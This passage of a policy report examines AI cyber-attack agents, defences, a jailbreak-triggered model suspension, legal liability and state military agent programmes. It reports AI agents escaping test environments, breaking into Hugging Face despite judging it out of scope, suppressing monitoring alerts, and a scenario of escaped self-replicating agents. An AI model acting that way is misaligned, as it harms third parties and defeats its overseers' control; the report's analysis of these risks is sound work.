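Whether AI helps the defender depends heavily on who installs the fix. A company that runs its software on its own servers can find a flaw, fix it and update every copy on the same day. If customers install updates themselves, the company may release a fix just as quickly but still leave most of them exposed for weeks.

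### Four layers of defence

The report that introduced the term HACCA groups countermeasures into four layers: delay, defend, detect and disrupt. It says that no single measure is likely to stop a capable agent reliably and that many of the measures are untested. The layers support one another, because delay gives defenders time to repair their systems and detection shows them what to disrupt.

Delay means slowing the spread of dangerous abilities to attackers. For example, a developer can guard against theft of a model's weights, the files of parameters that contain what it has learned. These files are so large that limiting how much data can leave a data centre can make stealing them take months instead of days, and by then the developer may have a better model. Scaffolds and research know-how take up far less space and are harder to protect. Guarding the weights also no longer delays attackers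 once another developer publishes a model of similar ability.

The defend layer is meant to leave attackers fewer weaknesses to use. It includes automated repair, which protects users only once they install the fixes, and rewriting old programs in languages that prevent whole classes of error. AI can make rewriting affordable for software that nobody would have paid a person to rewrite. But AI also writes a growing share of new code, which may contain more flaws than code written by people, so developers could add weaknesses while removing others.

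Detection gives defenders a chance to stop an attack before it does serious harm. One method is to set up decoys, which are machines or files that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. In an experiment by Singer and colleagues, attacking agents spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. Defenders can also use decoys to learn how agents behave and how common these agents are.

Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, nevertheless expect attacks by agents to be far harder to detect than conventional ones. Today's agents are noisy, but security software often looks for signs recorded in earlier attacks, and an agent that works differently each time may not produce them. Noisy attacks can also set off more warnings than a security team can review, so Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend using AI to sort the warnings.

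They also propose credentials that legitimate agents would present when contacting a power company or another operator of critical infrastructure. The operator could then look more closely at automated traffic that lacks a valid credential. This would work only if most legitimate agents had one, because otherwise nearly all the traffic without credentials would be harmless.

Disruption means cutting an active agent off from what it needs, such as computing power, money or a network connection. A cloud company can suspend an account at the first signs of misuse and shut down whole groups of computers if the danger is severe. Governments can also act, as the US Justice Department did when it used a court warrant to remove malicious software from hundreds of victims' machines.

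Disrupting an agent by switching off a data centre also cuts off the centre's legitimate customers, and an agent running in several countries may survive unless their governments act together. Disruption is therefore most practical early on, when there are few accounts or machines to shut down.

### Why hospitals and utilities are the hard case

All four layers require money or staff, which regional hospitals and water companies often lack. These organizations also can't install updates as fast as most businesses, because a hospital can't simply switch off equipment that patients depend on, and a water company has to test that an update won't interrupt the supply.

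Finding more flaws does not speed up repairs, and ordinary organisations already repair flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, while exploitation began after about five days on average. If the number of unrepaired flaws halves every 55 days, organisations will have repaired only 6% after five days. Working twice as fast would raise this to 12%, and repairing half within five days would require working 11 times as fast.

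These organisations need different tools from the ones that get most attention. The HACCA report recommends tools that list the machines an organisation owns, check whether a repair will break anything and show which flaws to repair first. Companies have little reason to develop these for customers with small budgets, so the report calls for governments and charities to fund them. That seems a better use of public money than funding another tool for finding flaws, which large software companies will pay for anyway.

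Automated tests of a whole network could also help, because a test by human specialists can cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. In a 2024 comparison by its developer, the XBOW system matched a very experienced human tester on about 100 challenges, taking 28 minutes instead of 40 hours. But a hospital that learns of a hundred weaknesses still needs people to fix them. The hospital would also be letting an attack agent into a network where a mistake could harm patients, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a reason for caution.

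Anthropic's expansion of Glasswing in June reached some of these sectors, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Many of the new partners make software that others rely on, and Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Including software makers is sensible because one repair can protect thousands of hospitals, but each hospital still has to install it.

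### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Glasswing is an example of differential access, in which a developer gives defenders a capability before likely attackers get it, or at the same time. A developer can promote low-risk tools to everyone, check the customers who want riskier ones and reserve the most dangerous for a few trusted defenders. In June 2026 the US government intervened in these decisions about access.

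| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic gives about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to bar foreign nationals; the company disables both models worldwide |
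| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| October | Anthropic widens access with reduced safeguards for security teams it has checked |

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model with abilities like those of Mythos Preview. A week later it released Fable 5, which it described as similarly capable, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Amazon researchers then reported a jailbreak, a way to get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Their warning reportedly prompted the US government's order restricting Fable 5.

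The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending Fable 5 for everyone, presumably because it couldn't verify the nationality of every user. The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

Anthropic's officials argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's findings, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had chosen to show her Amazon's report, so her view isn't fully independent. But if other models could do the same, removing one model from the market would have barely hindered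 attackers.

The government lifted its controls in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that the first step restored only Mythos 5, and only for a small group. This order made sense for defence because selected defenders could resume work while the model intended for the public stayed offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls four days later. Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

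Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide* notes that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often, such as ordinary debugging. Anthropic concedes that it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust.

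Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. Such a scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was.

### Customer checks, monitoring and bans

A filter has to judge a request mostly from its wording, but defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A software maker may want an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and a criminal may want the same exploit to break in. The state-backed spies who used Claude in 2025 told the model that they worked for security firms. Claude had little besides the conversation to judge that claim by, but an AI company can ask users for documents and contact their employers.

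Banks call such procedures "know your customer" checks. Cloud companies have mostly verified only that a customer can pay, with some extra checks for businesses. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program goes further. The company planned in June to use it to give many more organisations access to the strongest models for specific defensive tasks.

Checks at sign-up can't reveal what a customer will do later, so developers also monitor use. They can ban an account, warn the victims and pass what they learn to other companies. They can also disable malicious software that depends on their models. For example, an Android program called PROMPTSPY sent a description of the phone's screen to Google's model Gemini and carried out the actions the model chose. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

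Banning an account does not necessarily stop the person using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using intermediaries and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to models on a large scale. A banned attacker can also switch to another company's model. Kraprayoon and colleagues therefore propose a standard format for warnings and an exchange where model developers and cloud companies would share evidence about hostile agents. When an attack uses several models and rented computers, each company sees only part of it, so sharing evidence could reveal operations that no single company would recognise.

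Developers have a commercial reason to limit such monitoring, because customers dislike delays and false accusations. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude from the 2025 espionage campaign that defenders can't depend on models to regulate themselves. Their conclusion is a sound warning against relying on refusals alone, but Anthropic's staff did expose the campaign through monitoring.

### What restrictions on access cannot do

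None of these controls applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Restrictions on closed models can still give defenders more time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5.

Seven months is long enough for defenders to repair many flaws before a model that could exploit them is released, but the delay helps most if they install repairs for the flaws they find. Glasswing's record suggests that they spent much of the delay building up a backlog of unrepaired flaws. If that record is representative, the next restricted release would do more good with more money for repairs than with more partners.

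Restrictions also keep defenders out. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The expansion in June brought the number of groups with access to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). That is at most one in a thousand of those Anthropic expects to need it. The tighter filter on Fable 5 has a similar effect on a small scale, because a programmer trying to repair a flaw may have to use a weaker model. Opening access to everyone would solve this problem, but criminals would get the same tools and defenders would lose their current lead.

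A few people currently make that choice for everyone else. Anthropic selected the Glasswing partners and declined to name the new ones. All come from countries friendly to the United States, including Australia, France, India and Japan, according to a report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The order of 12 June then showed that one government could withdraw a model from users in allied countries without their consent. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing while the order was in force, warn that Europe can't treat American companies' safeguards as a stable substitute for its own controls.

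Someone has to decide who gets a dangerous model first, and a developer that knows the model well is a reasonable choice for the first few weeks. Leaving the decision with the developer for months is harder to justify if there are no published criteria and no way to appeal. People outside the countries given access still get some protection, because a fix to a common web browser reaches users everywhere. But those fixes don't help software written for one country's hospitals or power stations, which goes unprotected unless someone there has access to a capable model.

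## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does?

The operator is usually responsible for what an agent does. Nobody can prosecute or sue software, so responsibility has to fall on a person, a company or a state. Someone who launches an agent to break into computers commits a crime even if the agent picks the victim. The law is less settled when an agent attacks on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two lawsuits over that attack are before a California court. It is also unclear whether a civilian who launches an agent in wartime becomes a lawful target.

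### Operators who intended an attack

Computer-crime laws generally punish intentional access to a computer without permission, even if the offender doesn't know which computer it will be. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, does not require intent to access any particular computer, program or data. An activist who tells an agent to break into whatever freight companies it can find therefore has the necessary intent, even though the agent chooses the companies.

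The offender doesn't always have to intend the damage either. Robert Morris argued on appeal that he had not meant his 1988 worm to harm anything, but in 1991 a US federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the prosecution had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Congress has since rewritten the law so that the penalty depends partly on whether the offender caused damage intentionally, recklessly or otherwise. If an agent shut down a hospital on its way to a payment system, its operator would still be guilty of the break-in, but the sentence could depend on whether the operator knew of the risk.

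An operator is harder to convict when the agent commits a different kind of crime from the one the operator planned. Suppose the operator tells the agent to steal data, and it blackmails an employee without being told to. US law can hold members of a conspiracy responsible for one another's foreseeable crimes, but an agent isn't a person, so it can't be a conspirator. Prosecutors would have to prove that the operator intended to extort, and the instructions the operator gave the agent would probably be their best evidence.

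### Agents that attack without instructions

An operator who never wanted an attack usually lacks the intent that these offences require. One of the two California lawsuits, filed by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) on 29 September 2026, will test how far the law reaches in such a case. Its central argument, quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

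According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes such access. The part about causing access helps LASST because OpenAI's staff did not break in themselves. LASST also cites a section of the state's Civil Code, in effect since January 2026, under which a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

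That section removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. By the end of June, some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents in the test were using an improvised message board, but that doesn't show they knew the agents were inside another company's servers. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

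LASST points out that some agents described the attack in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". If employees had written this, a court might have attributed their knowledge to the company. No settled rule attributes what software "knows" to a company in the same way. If courts adopted one, a company could be liable for a knowing violation even if none of its staff knew about it.

LASST must also show that it was itself injured. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, calls Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff", but Hugging Face has not sued. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. This argument might succeed, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that diverted staff time can count as an injury when an organisation is defending its existing mission.

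LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI to access computers "knowingly" without authorisation, directly or through agents. Even if LASST wins, the order might not cover a repeat of the July attack, since OpenAI could again say it hadn't known. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the same court. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law requires the state to prove that OpenAI wanted the attack, so the suit is more promising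 than an ordinary hacking charge.

Part of the case is about deception. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies. The other part is about danger. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta rejects the picture of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He gives these reasons:

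- OpenAI knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments and training.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
- It had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

The escapes in May and June are the strongest evidence that the harm was foreseeable. The law generally asks whether a defendant could have expected that kind of harm, not the exact event. Agents that had already reached the internet without permission could plausibly attack something there. The decade of warnings is weaker evidence, because someone can expect criminals to misuse AI without expecting their own test to lead to an attack.

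*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure can't show what OpenAI should have expected in July, but it supports his request for a court order to prevent future harm.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

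Pusateri's main reply is that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He adds that since the attack OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising agents that depart from their instructions. The point about other labs could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it could also help Bonta argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the problem. Following common practice is also not a complete defence, since a whole industry can be careless.

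California wants the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants them to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the violations, and each pay up to $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the attack, although the orders may matter more to the company than either sum.

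The case has just begun, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Other states have also pressed the company. In August, Iowa led a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. In September, Bot Mutiny reports, Florida asked a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

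### Model developers and scaffold authors

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the model's developer and its operator. More often the operator is someone the developer doesn't know, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, in which state-backed spies used Anthropic's Claude. Liability for helping someone commit a crime generally requires knowledge or intent, and a developer that bans such users as soon as it finds them has neither.

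A victim could still sue the developer for negligence. The victim would have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the attack, which is difficult if the attacker could have switched to another model. The developer would also argue that the real cause was the attacker's decision to commit a crime. With an open-weight model, the dispute would be about whether the developer should have released it, since the developer can't supervise it afterwards.

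A revised EU directive on defective products will make some claims against developers easier. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. People can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position, and it covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury or the loss of private data.

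A scaffold's developer is usually harder to hold responsible than the operator. Under the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, countries agree to punish people who make or distribute hacking tools for criminal use, but not those who do so for authorised security testing. Programs such as CyberStrikeAI serve both purposes. A developer who publishes one for testers is probably safe from prosecution, but not if they advertise it to extortionists. The EU directive also exempts free software that its developers supply outside commercial activity.

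### Does launching an agent make a civilian a lawful target?

In war, the enemy may not attack civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only while they do so. Saito and colleagues ask whether a civilian who launches an agent is taking a direct part. The answer determines whether the enemy may use force against that person, but not whether a court may punish them, because civilians don't have soldiers' immunity from prosecution.

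The usual test comes from guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009. The guidance is influential but not binding. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three conditions:

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage a side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people or objects.
2. Direct causation: there is a sufficiently close causal link between the act and the harm.
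3. Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one side of the conflict or harm the other.

Saito and colleagues assume that their examples meet the first and third conditions and concentrate on causation. An act can satisfy that condition in two ways. It can bring about the harm "in one causal step", or it can be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that directly causes the harm. Distance and delay don't matter in themselves. Nor is it enough that the harm would not have happened without the act. The guidance gives examples of both kinds of conduct:

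| Civilian's act | Direct participation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laying a mine or setting a timer | Yes | The device carries out a decision that the civilian has already made |
| Guiding a drone or marking its target | Yes | The act is an integral part of a particular strike |
| Keeping lookout during an ambush | Yes | The act is part of the operation, even if the ambush could succeed without it |
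| Assembling or smuggling bomb parts | No | The harm comes from planting and detonating the bomb |
| Financing or producing weapons | No | The act only increases a side's capacity to fight |

In Saito and colleagues' main example, a hacker tells a group of agents to attack a Russian military logistics provider and then leaves. Over the following hours or days, the agents decide which flaws to use, what exploits to write, when to run them and how to get around the defences. Saito and colleagues conclude that launching the agents does not cause the harm in one step, because the harm comes from these later decisions.

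They argue that the exception for an integral part of an operation doesn't apply either. The exception connects people who contribute to the same operation, but the hacker is the only person here, and the agents can't count as the other participants because the test applies only to people. The operation also isn't concrete when the hacker acts. A drone strike has a target, a time and assigned roles before anyone contributes to it, while the agents work out most of their operation as they go.

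The hacker therefore falls into the same category as someone who finances weapons. Saito and colleagues think this goes against the rule's purpose, because the hacker deliberately directed a system to attack a particular military target.

Civilian hackers lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities, and it is unclear when that participation ends if agents carry out the attack. If it ends once the hacker has configured and launched the agents, it may be over before the enemy notices anything. If it lasts as long as the agents keep working, the hacker could be a lawful target days later, even while asleep. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, had already reported disagreement among its experts over how to treat a civilian who carries out repeated attacks.

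The problem does not arise if an AI system persuades a civilian to carry out an attack. Saito and colleagues note that the civilian's own act then causes the harm, although the civilian's intent may be harder to establish.

### The worm analogy

A worm also keeps working after its author has left, and infects computers the author has never heard of. Its author still causes the harm directly, so the same could be true of someone who launches an agent. Saito and colleagues reply that a worm only carries out decisions its author wrote into it. The author may not know which computers it will reach, just as someone who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it, but the rule for choosing victims is already fixed. An agent, however, makes new decisions from information it gathers after launch.

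This difference is real, but it doesn't justify the conclusion of Saito and colleagues. They don't count the agents as participants because the law classifies only people, yet they treat the agents' decisions as separating the hacker from the harm. If only human decisions matter, the last one before the harm is the decision to launch the agents, as it is with a worm.

The existing exclusions also fit this reading. Someone who assembles bomb parts isn't a direct participant because other people still have to plant and detonate the bomb, whereas nobody has to make a further decision after the hacker launches the agents. Saito and colleagues could answer that, under the guidance, an unbroken chain of events is not enough to make an act a direct cause. But the guidance's example is the bomb parts, where another person does intervene.

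Launching an agent against a named military target should therefore count as direct participation. The opposing argument is stronger when the operator states only a broad aim, such as reducing the enemy's fuel supply, without choosing a target. Extending the rule to such operators would also expose more civilians to lethal force, which is a humanitarian reason against doing so. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking movement, reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of its creation in 2022. Most of them may have done very little, and a movement that used agents could need only a one-sentence instruction from each volunteer.

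### Finding the person or state behind an agent

These rules help only if someone knows who launched the agent. Investigators have to trace the attack to a machine, connect the machine to a person and sometimes the person to a government. They often rely on an attacker's habits, such as working hours or favourite tools. But an agent can work around the clock, and unrelated attackers can use the same model and scaffold, so these habits may reveal little about the operator.

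Csernatoni and Pawlak add that agents often look like human users and can produce false signals. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. Investigators therefore can't assume that attacks involving different agents were launched by different people.

Automation can also help investigators. If the agent uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model may have a record of every instruction, as Anthropic did for the 2025 campaign.

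If a state's intelligence service launches an AI agent, the state is responsible for the operation even if the agent does something unexpected, because states are responsible for their own agencies even when officials exceed their instructions. In other cases, identifying the operator may not settle whether a state is responsible.

A state is generally responsible for what a private group does only if it instructed the group or directed or controlled its actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed rebels in Nicaragua but had not controlled the particular operations in which they broke the law. A government might similarly give a criminal gang an agent and ask the gang to make trouble for a rival's ports. If the gang passed on the request and the agent chose a port and shut it down, it would be difficult to prove that the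 government controlled that attack, because the request was vague and supplying the agent resembles arming the rebels. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect such problems of evidence to make it much harder to hold states accountable.

### Gaps in EU law

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that European rules were a poor fit for agents in July 2026, because legislators wrote them for human operators and software that behaves predictably. They identify several gaps:

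- The AI Act of 2024 does not treat agents as a separate category. It prohibits a few uses of AI and regulates others that it lists as high-risk.
- It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, where states may develop the most powerful attack agents.
- EU rules put too much of the burden on developers and too little on the organisations that give an agent access to their data and systems.
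- Certification checks a product before it goes on sale, but an agent may behave differently once it gets new tools or reads hostile text.
- The Cybersecurity Package of 2026 concentrates on insecure components, foreign suppliers and attacks from outside, and gives little guidance on a trusted agent that someone has hijacked.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply to any agent. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as managing a water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

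The rules for general-purpose models matter more for attack agents, and they have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. However, the act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so the act might not have applied to them.

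Someone who uses an agent to break into a European company is already committing a crime, and stricter certification wouldn't deter them. The gaps matter mainly for the people who could prevent an attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak want organisations to monitor and limit what their agents do. They also want shared channels for reporting agents that behave strangely, and clear legal authority to cut attackers off from computing, hosting and payment services. Cutting off services would probably be the most effective of these measures against hostile operators, who have no reason to monitor their own agents but still need somewhere to run them.

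### Would a record of the instructions help?

Several of these disputes depend on what the operator told the agent. Saito and colleagues want hosting companies to log the granularity level of each launch, along with the names of the model and the customer.

Such a record could help a court decide whether an operator intended an attack or an agent exceeded its instructions, and how closely a government had directed a private group. But a level alone would be weak evidence, since even Saito and colleagues' main example is hard to place on the scale. It would be better to keep the instructions themselves for a court to judge later. This would intrude more on ordinary customers' privacy, so companies should release the instructions only under a court order.

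Companies have little reason to keep these records voluntarily. Saito and colleagues point out that the records would cost money without earning any, and could expose a company to legal trouble if one of its customers was an attacker. No existing rule requires the records. The company would also have to prove that nobody had altered them, which current logging systems can't guarantee.

The biggest weakness is still that hosting companies cannot see agents launched on private hardware, which Saito and colleagues expect the civilian hackers in their main example to use. Recording instructions at the company that supplies the model would partly fix this, because many scaffolds on private computers still send requests to a commercial model. But an attacker who runs both the scaffold and an open-weight model privately would leave no such record, so investigators would have to find the attacker's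 computer, as Google did when the operator of exploit_agent left a server exposed.

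## Should states build such agents, and within what limits?

States have good reasons to build and test these agents, and some reasons to use them for spying and against criminals. The evidence does not justify agents that copy themselves freely or retaliate without a human decision. A general ban would probably fail because no state could check whether its rivals were obeying it. States should therefore start with measures that make them safer even if rivals don't adopt them, such as building agents that stop working after a set time and making sure people can run water systems by hand.

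### What states hope to gain

The clearest benefit is cheaper labour. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on the HACCA report, cites Jon Bateman's research on Russia's cyber campaign in Ukraine, where Russian operators used up their prepared tools within weeks of the 2022 invasion and resorted to cruder methods. Agents could have continued the skilled work in parallel. They could also make spying cheaper, because intelligence services currently need skilled people to maintain hidden access to a network for months or years.

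Agents are also fast. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, claimed that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so an agent working all 48 hours would be about 20 times as fast per hour. This is one example chosen by a commander, and it concerns analysis, so it doesn't show how much faster an attack would be.

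Deterrence is a weaker reason to build these agents. A country can display a missile without losing it, but if it reveals its access to a rival's power grid, the rival can find and close that access. The HACCA report therefore predicts that agents will add little to deterrence, even though they could make attacks more damaging. It cites a study of rival states from 2000 to 2014 in which cyber operations produced political concessions only 4% of the time, usually alongside sanctions or military threats.

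### What is public about state programmes

Most of the public information is about the United States. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promised to adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption". Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* adds that in May the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified systems. In June there were reports that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations.

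The most specific evidence comes from documents that Army Cyber Command sent to potential contractors, which Biddle obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026). They describe ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage programme for agents that move through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), adds that the software would hop from device to device much like a worm. The command did not answer questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

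Eubank says people still supervise all of the command's agents. The agents check in with a human team every day, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do alone. In August he said the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

Both accounts can be true, because the documents describe what the Army wants and Eubank describes what it does now. But the Army plans to relax its supervision. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes its published roadmap, which leads to semi-autonomous agents by 2033. An agent deep inside a foreign network would also be hard to supervise daily, since every message it sent back could expose it.

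David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". He said that AI systems have already knowingly attacked unintended targets. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because many of the agents had noted that the company was outside their task.

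Much less is public about other countries. Besides the espionage campaign that used Claude in 2025, Just Security mentions an attack that Taiwan disclosed in August 2026. Investigators suspect that groups linked to China carried it out. According to the Israeli company Dream, agents handled the attack from reconnaissance to data theft, then moved on to the government's technology suppliers.

### Private firms in government operations

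In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which private American companies will spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups for the government. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the memorandum that created it, sets these main conditions:

- Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts.
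- They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to count as a use of force under international law.
- A company that discovers it has exceeded its approval, for instance by targeting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately.
- The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company loses if it breaks its contract.

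The memorandum gave officials 60 days to write detailed procedures, and a classified annex contains further rules. Just Security points out that the public text does not exclude AI agents.

These conditions suit operations run by people better than operations run by agents. If a proper review takes an hour and both officials examine every case, they can approve about eight operations a day, far fewer than agents could carry out. The officials would have to rush their reviews or approve broader operations, and either would leave more decisions to the agent. The duty to stop helps only if the company notices the mistake. OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

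An agent could also hit a foreign government by mistake. The presidential memorandum rules out attacks only on groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials will assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A Russian gang that sometimes works for an intelligence service could therefore be a target. CSIS, a Washington research centre, warns in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that it can take months to tell such groups apart. Its analysis also says that the memorandum forbids attacks on groups associated with a state, which is a broader ban than the one in the text.

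CSIS recommends a list of permitted targets and a pilot project, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. Wallet seizures would be a sensible start because officials could name each wallet in advance and return the money after a mistake. Just Security also proposes realistic testing, built-in ways to stop an agent, tamper-proof records and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits.

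### How could a military agent cause a catastrophe?

Dubber and Lazar argued in June 2025 that military agents could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. Their argument has five steps:

1. States will aim these agents at civilian infrastructure to gain leverage over their rivals.
2. Some states will build a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. This would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons.
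3. Fear of falling behind will lead states to use agents before they have tested them properly.
4. A state will lose control of an agent, either during an operation or because the agent escapes while it is still in development.
5. The agent will spread copies or parts of itself across many networks. If defenders remove some of them, the rest will make replacements.

Getting rid of such an agent completely, they argue, could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

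The fourth step has the best support, which comes from the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack lasted only days, and its agents relied on OpenAI's computing power. A military agent that escaped would need its own processors.

The fifth step is therefore harder to accept. In reply to doubts that an agent could copy something as large as an AI model unnoticed, Dubber and Lazar list breaches in which large organisations lost hundreds of gigabytes of data without detecting it in time. These cases suggest that it could. Hiding the processors that run the model is harder. Splitting the model among distant machines would spread the load, and they concede that this makes it slower, but they call this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. They may be right, but no public case shows an agent surviving in this way.

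The first step is too broad. In one dataset cited in the HACCA report, about 60% of publicly attributed state cyber incidents were espionage and 11% did serious damage to systems. States do attack infrastructure, but an agent built to steal documents would have no obvious reason to attack a power station after escaping.

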